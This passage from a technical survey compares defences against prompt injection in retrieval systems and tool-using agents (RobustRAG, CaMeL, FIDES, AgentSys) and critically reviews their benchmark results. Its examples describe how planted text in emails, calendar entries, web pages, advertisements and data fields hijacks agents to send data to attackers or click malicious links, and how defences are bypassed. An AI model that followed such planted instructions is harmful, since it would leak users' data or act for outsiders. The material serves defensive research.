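| Mistral 7B, keywords | 71 | 38 | 72 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 62 | 37 | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary RAG | 61 | 0 | 9 | 76 |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64 | 34 | 64 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61 | 31 | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary RAG | 65.4 | 0 | 51.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 56.4 | 37.8 | 51.6 | 4.6 |

RobustRAG helps the two small models a lot and in most cases lowers their accuracy only slightly. It also worked against planted instructions, reducing their success rate on Llama 2 from 97% to 12% with its keyword method and to 5% with its decoding method. With Mistral, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times, because each context is short.

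The guaranteed accuracy is much lower than the measured accuracy under attack. With Mistral and keywords, the system answered 72% of questions correctly under this attack, but the researchers could guarantee only 38% against every possible passage. A better attack might lower the measured accuracy towards the guarantee. The guaranteed accuracy is much higher for multiple-choice questions, which have a fixed list of answers. For Mistral it was 71%, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack.

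The GPT-3.5 results are less encouraging. Ordinary RAG already resisted the false passage fairly well, and RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 9 points when there was no attack. Under attack, accuracy was the same with and without the defence. RobustRAG prevented most of the attacker's chosen answers, but other errors or failures to answer replaced them. That may be worthwhile when a particular false answer would be dangerous, such as a false bank account number. If newer models resist single false passages better than GPT-3.5 did, the gain from isolating documents could be even smaller, though the guarantee would still be useful against stronger attacks.

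RobustRAG reduced the quality of longer answers more. The researchers asked for short biographies and had a model score them out of 100. Without an attack, GPT-3.5's score fell from 76.6 to 59.4 with the keyword method. Mistral's fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with the keyword method, or to 71.2 with the version of decoding that favours accuracy. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) criticises RobustRAG for this weakness with complex texts, and proposes looking for a "consistent majority" among the retrieved documents instead.

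### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a manager asks whether the supplier that won the March contract has ever been fined. One document names the winner and another lists companies that received fines. A model needs both to answer, so if it reads each one separately, it has to reply "I don't know" both times. RobustRAG would then have no useful answers to combine, even without an attack.

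Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts. For the manager's question, the system would first find out who won the contract, then whether that company had been fined. This would work, but an attacker could target either part. Even without isolation, RAG systems have more trouble with questions that need several passages. *RARE* (2025) altered questions, documents and search results and found that the systems generally coped better when one passage was enough.

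The model can also read passages in small groups. With groups of three, RobustRAG's decoding version, run with Mistral, recovered the 7 points of accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA, but its certifiable accuracy fell. Ten passages make only four groups, so one false passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) bases its guarantee on all possible groups of n passages from the K that the system retrieves. If ε of the passages are false, the groups without a false passage must outnumber the rest. This means that C(K − ε, n) must be more than half of C(K, n), where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. The guarantee tolerates fewer false passages as n, the number of passages a model can combine, increases. For example, ten passages make 45 pairs. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is more than half, but three leave only 21.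 Ten passages also make 120 groups of three, and two false passages leave only 56 clean groups, which is less than half.

### When the attacker fills the search results

RobustRAG cannot help when most of the useful passages come from the attacker. In the original PoisonedRAG setting, with five planted passages and k = 5, nearly every isolated answer would be false, so the false answer would win the vote. With k = 10, five planted passages would make up half the context, and Xiang and colleagues found that certifiable accuracy then falls to zero. The attack in their test, with one false passage in ten, is therefore much easier to defend against than the attack by Zou and colleagues.

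Retrieving more passages improved both accuracy and the guarantee in RobustRAG, though the gains became smaller above ten, so an additional passage does not always add risk. But extra passages help only if they contain the answer. If an attacker planted five of the twenty passages a system retrieves, perhaps only three of the other fifteen mention the subject.

Xiang and colleagues think it is realistic to expect only a few false passages in web search results, because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This argument is less convincing for a mailbox or shared folder, where an outsider can send any number of documents. RobustRAG also counts passages rather than authors, so someone who writes six messages can receive six votes. A single long message could have the same effect if the software splits it into passages, as Aim's researchers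 expected Copilot to do with the EchoLeak email.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) objects instead that each isolated model still reads the attacker's original text. Its design converts passages into structured claims before any agent can act on them. This makes it harder to insert an instruction, but it doesn't correct false claims.

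## CaMeL: a planning model that never reads untrusted text

RobustRAG limits how far one false document can affect an answer. Agents with tools need a different kind of protection, because one planted instruction may be enough to make them send an email or move money. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads text from outsiders. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, identified a gap in this proposal and introduced CaMeL, a system built to close it.

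### The dual LLM proposal

Willison calls the planner the privileged model and the reader the quarantined model. He advises developers to assume that the reader, which has no tools, may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program called the controller runs the tools and determines what text each model receives.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The planner sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the email's text to the reader, stores the reader's summary as $VAR2 and again returns only the name. Finally, the planner requests that the controller display $VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete the whole mailbox, the reader may try to follow it but cannot delete anything, and the planner, which could delete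 the mailbox, never receives the order.

Willison lets the reader's answer go to the planner only if the controller can check that it is one of a fixed set of categories. An answer that can only be "invoice" or "not invoice" cannot contain a new instruction.

He called his own design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. Attackers can also exploit the user. A summary written by a hijacked reader model might persuade her to paste private data into a website, or she might copy malicious text into her own request, which the planner trusts.

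An attacker can exploit the gap that the DeepMind researchers found even when there is no mistake. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. The planner can work out the steps from the request, but the reader has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead. The planner then passes on this address without reading it, and the controller sends the document to the attacker.

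This attack uses only actions the user asked for. The dual LLM design protects the control flow (the choice and order of actions) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one action to the next).

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before any tool has returned anything. It uses a restricted form of Python, a programming language that most models already write well. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. If the user supplies the boss's address, the program might look like this:

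```
entries = read_calendar("today")
summary = ask_reader("List these meetings by time", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the calendar entries and stores them as `entries`. It gives them to the reader with the planner's question, stores the answer as `summary`, and then sends the email. The planner receives neither the entries nor the summary.

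The planner can also specify the type of answer the reader must return, such as a date or an email address. This keeps a paragraph of instructions out of a field meant for an address, but the address itself may still be the attacker's.

To deal with that, the interpreter gives every value labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The DeepMind researchers call these labels capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions, so an address that the reader extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, a rule written for that tool. A policy for sending email might allow recipients the user named and require her approval for any others.

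Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction for assistants to forward her mailbox to another address. The recipient stays the same because it came from her request. The actions also stay the same because the program was finished before anyone opened the invitation, and no line in it searches the mailbox. The reader cannot include any emails in the summary because it received only the calendar entries.

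The injection can, however, change the body of the message. The reader might leave out a meeting, give a wrong time, add a link to a fraudulent site, or write an instruction meant for the boss's own assistant. The message would come from the user's real account, so her boss would have little reason to doubt it. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could not send any schedule that included an outsider's invitation.

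The labels do help when the calendar holds something the boss should not read. If one entry is labeled as readable only by the user and her lawyer, the summary inherits that restriction, and a policy that checks who may read the summary will block the email to the boss. In Bob's case, a policy can stop the document from going to an unfamiliar address, even though the planner chose the right action.

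Someone has to write and update these policies. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and users start approving everything without looking. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge both problems and do not claim to have fully solved prompt injection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. Even so, he considered CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that did not simply add more AI.

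Labels also miss information that leaks through a program's behaviour. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that contacts a website as many times as a secret number specifies. The website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though no single request contains it. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value also leaks information. The paper proposes limiting such loops and requiring approval for actions inside them.

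The split also helps protect the user's privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees her request but none of her emails or files. Reading is usually easier than planning, so a smaller model on her own computer might serve as the reader.

### Results on AgentDojo

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two injections that succeeded in tests by CaMeL's developers. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document. The developers do not expect CaMeL to prevent this, because the user handed control to whoever wrote the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's check found the attacker's phrase in the quotation and recorded the injection as successful.

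Other researchers have since run CaMeL and confirmed that it stops attacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded. In *Kairos* (2026), which tested three models with CaMeL's policies switched on, the success rate was between 0% and 0.4%. Most of the automatically generated attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026) failed too.

In the same reruns, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the original 67%. In the SecureClaw tests, it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about 30%, while SecureClaw's own defence completed 59. In the Kairos tests, CaMeL completed about 40% of ordinary tasks with two of the models and 26% with the third. Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls but not what it reads, completed roughly 70% to 80% with the first two models but let through 5% to 12% of attacks. With the third model, Progent completed only about 30%, so that model's weakness probably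 explains part of CaMeL's low score.

Each team was comparing CaMeL with its own defence, so it had less reason to tune CaMeL. SecureClaw's researchers also had to adapt the published code to their version of the benchmark. Even so, the two teams separately found that CaMeL failed most ordinary tasks, so 67% looks optimistic for a company that installs the code without tuning it.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from separating the planner from untrusted text and how much from the policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. The attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, so this separation alone was nearly enough in these tests. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, however, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 model when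 policy checks were off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The results probably differ because many standard attacks need an extra action, which the separation prevents, while others only need to change a value in an action the user requested.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The planner cannot turn some requests into a program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in her to-do app. One entry may require an email and another a bank transfer. The planner cannot know which actions are needed without reading the list, and an outsider may have written some of the entries.

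Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions would solve it whatever the data contain, and data-dependent otherwise. They classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 43% in the bank and Slack settings. A defence that hides all untrusted text from the planner will therefore look much better on office tasks than on banking tasks.

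CaMeL can handle some data-dependent tasks because its programs can contain branches. For instance, the planner can write a program that creates a calendar event if the reader finds a meeting request in an email. An attacker can then influence whether the program creates the event, but cannot add an action that the planner did not include in a branch. This works only when the planner can foresee the possible cases.

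A capable planner may write a program that gets around the restriction. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a case in which a user asked a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, and the text in the file determined which branch ran. This effectively rebuilt an ordinary agent inside the program. With policies switched off, two injections succeeded this way, even though the planner never read the file. Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context therefore doesn't protect the agent's actions if the planner writes a program that lets the text choose them.

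### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They argue that developers should build more limited agents, in which untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it. They describe six patterns for such agents and use CaMeL as the example of one.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads what the action returns. A customer service chatbot, for example, might send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. This makes the agent immune to instructions in the returned data, but it can do only what its developers thought of in advance.

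A plan-then-execute agent lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data and cannot add more afterwards. It can still read the results and use them to fill in the details of later calls. That can be dangerous with powerful tools. For example, injected text could cause an agent that planned only to find and move files to move confidential ones to a public drive.

RobustRAG uses the map-reduce pattern. For example, to collect this month's invoices, one model per file answers only whether the file is an invoice, and another model emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it cannot make the agent send a different file.

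Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a reader has no tools and a planner refers to the reader's answers by name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that when such an agent drafts a reply, a hijacked reader can still take sensitive information from its context and hide it in the draft, for instance in invisible characters.

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern, in which the planner writes a program that calls tools and readers. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a program can contain loops and conditions, so the planner can write one that sends a holiday notice to each of the user's regular collaborators without being told in advance how many there are.

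Context minimization, the remaining pattern, removes text from the context when the agent no longer needs it. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, that text is the user's own prompt. A customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the context. The model then writes its reply from the database results alone, so the discount instructions are no longer there to influence the price it quotes.

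Deleting the prompt is useful when the user is the attacker, or has copied a malicious prompt from a website without realising it. The other patterns mostly rely on the request being trustworthy. But deletion does nothing about instructions in the database results, and the customer's message can still affect the query while the model is writing it. The chatbot also loses any part of the question that did not make it into the query. If the customer asked for a car that fits three child seats and the query covered only price and model, the reply cannot address the seats. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a furniture shop's chatbot keep a cleaned-up version of the request.

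### FIDES: reading at the price of permissions

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also labels data and checks policies before tool calls. But its planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and it may read untrusted text, though it loses some of its permissions when it does.

The label on each piece of data records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

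The planner's context also has a label. In a simple version of the system, reading one outsider's email makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy then blocks every consequential action. This follows the principle David C passed on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. But an agent asked to read three emails and post them to Slack then loses permission to post as soon as it has read them.

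FIDES avoids much of this by hiding only what would make the context's label more restrictive. When a tool returns a list of bank transactions, for example, FIDES may show the planner the dates and amounts, which the bank generated, but replace each description, which the sender wrote, with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a reader about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but the context then takes on the text's label, and the planner can no longer use certain tools.

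A compromise between hiding a text from the planner and showing it in full is to let the planner see a restricted answer about it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner asks a reader for only a yes or no, and sees the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date, time and participants, and passes these to the calendar tool without seeing them.

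The yes-or-no answer came from untrusted text, so it should make the context untrusted. But FIDES also records how much information each type of answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among eight options carries three, and free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let the planner act on a one-bit answer but not on free text. This limits an attacker's influence, though one bit can still matter if it decides whether to pay an invoice.

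Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an attack that knows which tools the agent has. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without policies. FIDES without policies allowed 21, mainly because the planner was free to open variables and continue. With policies, they counted zero, though AgentDojo recorded three that the researchers reclassified after checking them by hand. Some of the cases they reclassified across all the systems were harmless under their policies, such as Slack messages without links, so a count of zero means that no injection broke the policies they had written.

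They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. This was a reasonable way to test whether the rules work once the labels are right. A company would have to decide for itself which fields an attacker could reach, and an attacker could exploit any field the company wrongly trusted.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

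| System | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| All tool results hidden, policies | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent without protection. An ordinary agent under the same policies averaged 42%, and FIDES outperformed it only on the office, bank and Slack tasks. In the travel setting, the policies allowed most of the necessary tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text gained little. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

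Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. In another task, the user wanted her password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. This completed the task without breaking any rule, but the planner might have decided differently if it had read what the payment was for.

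Like CaMeL, FIDES does not prevent leaks through the order or number of an agent's actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee that would rule out these leaks, but it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read confidential data.

### Several agents

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if every agent runs CaMeL, and found that it is not. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieves the applicants' details, which include a planted request to email the details to an outside address. Neither the coordinating agent's planner nor the database agent's planner ever sees this request.

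The coordinating agent then inserts the summary into an instruction for a third agent, which sends messages. The summary is still untrusted, but the instruction doesn't label it that way, so the third agent treats everything in the instruction as coming from its user. Its planner reads the planted request and adds a line to its program that emails the data to the attacker.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner reads only the trusted instruction, and its program handles the data as labeled variables. This lowered the attack success rate from 0.2%, when agents were protected separately, to 0.0%. The average difference is small, but the applicant example shows that an attacker who targets the handover can get a complete set of personal records. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest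 of the five models tested.

### Computer use

An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally takes a screenshot after each step and then decides where to click next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program in advance with a branch for each situation it can foresee. The program calls a reader to describe the screen, checks whether the description matches a prediction, such as a visible cookie notice, and takes the branch written for that case.

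CaMeL programs for computer use averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with about 52 lines and 5 tool calls for a typical AgentDojo program. About half of a computer-use plan was never used in a given run.

The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers, office software and other programs. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically checked tasks. With isolation, the system completed 28% of these tasks in a single attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Relying on the higher figure means assuming that someone can recognise which attempt worked, or that the failed ones did no harm.

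For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, the paper reports a 19% improvement, from 24.4% of all tasks to 29.0%, but the 29.0% is based on three attempts per task. With one attempt, and the same 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as successful by default, the success rate would be about 22%, slightly worse than without the defence. Three quite different readers scored within about three points of each other on the same 60 tasks, so better planners would probably help more than better readers.

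Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which solved 33% of those 60 tasks in one attempt, compared with 42% for CaMeL. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resends the full history to the planner at every step. For a long task on a screen, writing the whole plan at once therefore uses far fewer tokens.

They left the data policies out of both systems because such rules are hard to apply to clicks. A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, but a click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under it. This allows an attack they call branch steering. Many plans contain a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The reader reports a cookie notice, the program clicks on it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

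Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code stopped this attack when the advertisement was a simple image, but not when it carried its own code. A second model could not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without rejecting many harmless pages. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels fooled both the model reading the screen and the checks. An attacker still cannot add an action to the plan, but a planned click on a screen can have almost any effect.

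### Adoption by 2026

Google and Microsoft have both published code for their systems, and Foerster and colleagues built their computer-use agent on it. The other studies from 2026 show that CaMeL is now a standard comparison for new defences. Microsoft also advises developers to use information-flow control, though this is weaker evidence of adoption than a released product would be. Both systems take a lot of work to deploy. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations, which may have hundreds of tools, to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules unless they manage the rules centrally. Foerster and colleagues add that there is no automatic way to derive the rules, and that users differ in what they are willing to share.

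## AgentSys: passing only declared fields from tool outputs to the main agent

CaMeL's planner writes its program before reading anything, so it does poorly on tasks whose next step depends on what a file or message contains. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a system whose main agent chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, but receives only a few named fields from each tool's output. They also ran the system with its other safeguards switched off, which shows how much protection the separate contexts give on their own.

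### Planted instructions that stay in the context

An ordinary agent rereads a planted instruction at every later step. Wen and colleagues measured the success rate of attacks on an unprotected agent in AgentDojo, grouped by which tool result first contained the injection. The table shows the rates in percent.

| Tool calls in the task | First result | Second result | Third result | Fourth result |
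|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 35.00 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 60.53 | 15.38 | 5.88 | 0 |

AgentSys concludes that an instruction that stays in the context gives the attacker several chances to succeed. This is plausible, but the paper did not test the same injection at different points in the same task. AgentDojo fixes the position of each injection, so one that arrives first often belongs to a different task from one that arrives third. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. Attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded 57.14% of the time in the Slack setting and 13.57% in the travel setting.

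The success rates in the table seem to depend on the tasks, not only on how many tool calls remain after the injection. The agent has one call left when the injection is in the first of two results, the second of three or the third of four, yet the success rates for these positions are 15.87%, 35.00% and 5.88%. Some rates in the table may also be based on very few cases, since one success in 17 gives 5.88% and two in 13 give 15.38%.

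A simpler explanation for the zeros is that most attacks need at least one tool call after the agent has read the instruction, so an injection in the last result comes too late. If the researchers counted the calls in the attacked run, a successful attack would also add calls and move the run to a lower row of the table. That would raise the success rates for longer runs even if repeated reading had no effect. A cleaner test would use the same task each time and delete the injected text after one step.

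### Long contexts and ordinary accuracy

Wen and colleagues argue that long contexts also make agents worse at ordinary tasks. They report that an unprotected agent scored 44.46% on tasks with up to three tool calls and 19.08% on longer ones, which they call a 57% decline. But each figure is the agent's success rate on that group multiplied by the group's share of all tasks, so the two add up to its overall score of 63.54%. If there were fewer long tasks than short ones, the second figure would be lower even for an agent that did equally well on both.

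AgentSys scored 24.58 on long tasks, 5.5 points higher than the unprotected agent, but 39.78 on short tasks, 4.7 points lower.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides better evidence that length can reduce accuracy. It tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With long inputs, the models could still find the relevant information but used it less well. On the Var Sum task, Llama's accuracy dropped 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its retrieval score dropped only 8%. In a programming test, Mistral's retrieval score rose as its accuracy fell.

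Unlike these inputs, an agent's context grows over many turns and comes from many sources. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) points out that most research on the subject has used a single long input. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length and found that success declined as the number of dependent steps grew. With an ordinary context, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the task doubled in length. Padding the context lowered success overall but did not clearly make the decline steeper. Compressing the context made it steeper, with the odds halving at each doubling.

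Shortening a context can remove information the agent needs later. AgentSys tries to avoid this by having the main agent specify which information it needs, so the system's accuracy depends on how well the main agent can predict what will be useful.

### Declaring the fields before the tool runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a project schedule to her colleagues at a partner company, whose names and email addresses are on a web page. The main agent calls a tool to read the page and, in the same call, declares which fields it wants and the type of each. In an example from Wen et al., the agent asks for a list called "Colleagues", in which each entry has a name and an email address, both strings (pieces of text). The agent declares these fields before it sees the page, so nothing on the page can make it ask for more.

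A worker, a short-lived agent with its own context, receives the tool's full output, the declared fields and a list of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's conversation. It returns a JSON object, text that pairs field names with values. Ordinary software checks that the object is valid JSON and adds it to the main agent's context.

If the page also contains a paragraph telling assistants to forward the user's mail, a worker that functions correctly leaves that paragraph out because it is neither a name nor an address. The main agent then continues with only the names and addresses, and the software discards the worker's context.

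The main agent can base its next step on these values. If the page lists nobody, for example, it can search the mailbox instead, whereas CaMeL could do this only if its planner had foreseen the case. But the main agent in AgentSys reads text that an attacker may have written, which CaMeL's planner never does.

Workers can use tools too. If the page gives only names, a worker might look up the addresses in the user's contacts, and another worker would read the results. Because a hijacked worker might try to send mail, a separate model, the validator, must approve any call by a worker that could change something, such as sending a message, buying an item or editing a file. The validator sees the user's request and the list of calls with their arguments, but no tool outputs. An attacker's words could still reach it if a hijacked worker copied them into an argument, such as the body of an email.

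If the validator rejects a call, another model, the sanitizer, deletes anything in the tool's output that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the worker returns an error. The validator does not check the main agent's own calls, so it cannot stop the main agent from following an instruction that reached it through one of the fields.

### What a string field can carry

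The name field should contain something like "Alice", but a string can hold any text. Wen and colleagues give the example of a name followed by an order to ignore previous instructions. If an attacker can edit an entry on the page and enters a name like this, a worker that copies it faithfully will pass the order to the main agent.

The attacker could also replace Alice's address with his own, as in the example of Bob's document. CaMeL's labels can prevent this, but AgentSys does not track where values came from.

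Numbers and yes-or-no values cannot carry an instruction, though they can be false. Software could also require an email field to hold a single address and limit the length of a name. AgentSys accepts any valid JSON object, even though its developers describe the returned values as "schema-validated". The declared fields only guide the worker, so a hijacked worker could add a field that the main agent never requested.

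Asking for few fields can also lose useful information. The page might say that Alice is on leave and that Bruno is handling the project, but an agent that asked only for names and addresses would not learn this. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that fields are hard to choose when an agent does not yet know what it will find. The agent could ask for a general summary, but this would give the attacker more room to insert instructions.

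*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) suggests that taking tools away from the agent that reads untrusted text protects more than the JSON format does. The researchers tried 22,899 attacks on a single unprotected agent and reran the 649 that succeeded. Of these, 211 had worked in a test where an undefended agent summarised ten emails. With JSON checks alone, 30 still succeeded. With two agents, where the one reading the emails could not send any, 1 succeeded, and with both measures none did. The researchers chose these attacks because they worked on a single agent, so attacks written for the split system might succeed more often. AgentSys needs its validator because its workers keep their tools.

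### Isolation with and without the other checks

Wen and colleagues tested different parts of AgentSys on GPT-4o-mini, using one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. All figures are percentages.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54 | 30.66 |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 62.49 | 8.62 |
| Isolation alone | 56.10 | 2.19 |
| Isolation and validator | 57.66 | 1.54 |
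| Isolation, every output sanitized | 50.85 | 0.18 |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36 | 0.78 |

Isolation alone stopped about 93% of the attacks that worked on the unprotected agent, while the validator and sanitizer without isolation stopped about 72%. But isolation lowered benign utility by more than 7 points, compared with about 1 point for the validator and sanitizer.

Sanitizing every output stopped nearly all attacks but lowered task performance by almost 13 points, because the sanitizer also deleted text that the agent needed. The full system calls the sanitizer only after the validator rejects something, which may explain why it keeps more useful text.

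When nobody was attacking, the full AgentSys system completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent, while isolation alone completed fewer. Wen and colleagues credit the shorter context for AgentSys's advantage, but isolation alone gives the main agent the same short context, so context length doesn't explain why the full system did better than isolation alone. The validator may have stopped workers from taking unnecessary actions, or the difference may partly be chance.

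AgentSys's overall advantage also depends on giving AgentDojo's four settings equal weight in the average, although the bank has 16 ordinary tasks and the office has 40. The percentages correspond to 64 of the 97 tasks completed for AgentSys and 66 for the unprotected agent. AgentSys did better on travel and Slack tasks but worse on bank and office tasks. In the office, it completed 67.5% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for the unprotected agent. The results therefore do not show that isolation made this agent more useful.

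The attack figures may also come from different sets of tests. The unprotected agent's rate in the office setting, 17.92%, matches 43 successes in the 240 office pairs of AgentDojo's first version. The AgentSys rate, 0.36%, matches 2 successes in the 560 office pairs of a later version. AgentSys also sharply reduced successful attacks in the other three settings, so this difference hardly affects the broad result.

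### Comparison with CaMeL, IsolateGPT and other defences

The researchers also reran several published defences with GPT-4o-mini. IsolateGPT keeps each application in a separate container. DRIFT starts with a plan but lets a validator approve changes to it. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes similar tool calls, which would suggest that a document is directing the agent. The tool filter and Progent restrict which tool calls the agent can make.

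| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 6.25 | 6.39 | 0 |
| CaMeL | 29.97 | 33.39 | 0 |
| MELON | 57.61 | 17.36 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT | 58.48 | 47.91 | 1.29 |
| Tool filter | 61.53 | 50.72 | 8.34 |
| Progent | 63.42 | 47.04 | 7.17 |
| AgentSys | 64.36 | 52.87 | 0.78 |

CaMeL's score of about 30% agrees with the SecureClaw rerun. IsolateGPT completed so few tasks that its perfect security score means little.

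AgentSys had the best combination of security and utility in this comparison, but as with the earlier CaMeL reruns, the researchers probably knew best how to configure their own system. Despite its shorter contexts, AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the unprotected agent, because its workers, validator and sanitizer all require additional model calls. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens and DRIFT used 2.37 million.

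The ranking might change on longer tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 open-ended tasks that average 7.1 steps. Agents protected by defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, DRIFT and the tool filter, completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent. AgentSys can adjust its plan, but the tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. Its main agent would need to request these in a text field, which could also carry harmful instructions.

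### Other models and adaptive attacks

The benefit of AgentSys varied considerably between models. Each cell shows the percentage without the defence, followed by the percentage with it.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.54 → 64.36 | 30.66 → 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 70.86 → 76.68 | 51.68 → 2.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75 → 74.87 | 3.79 → 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31 → 84.12 | 7.84 → 1.15 |
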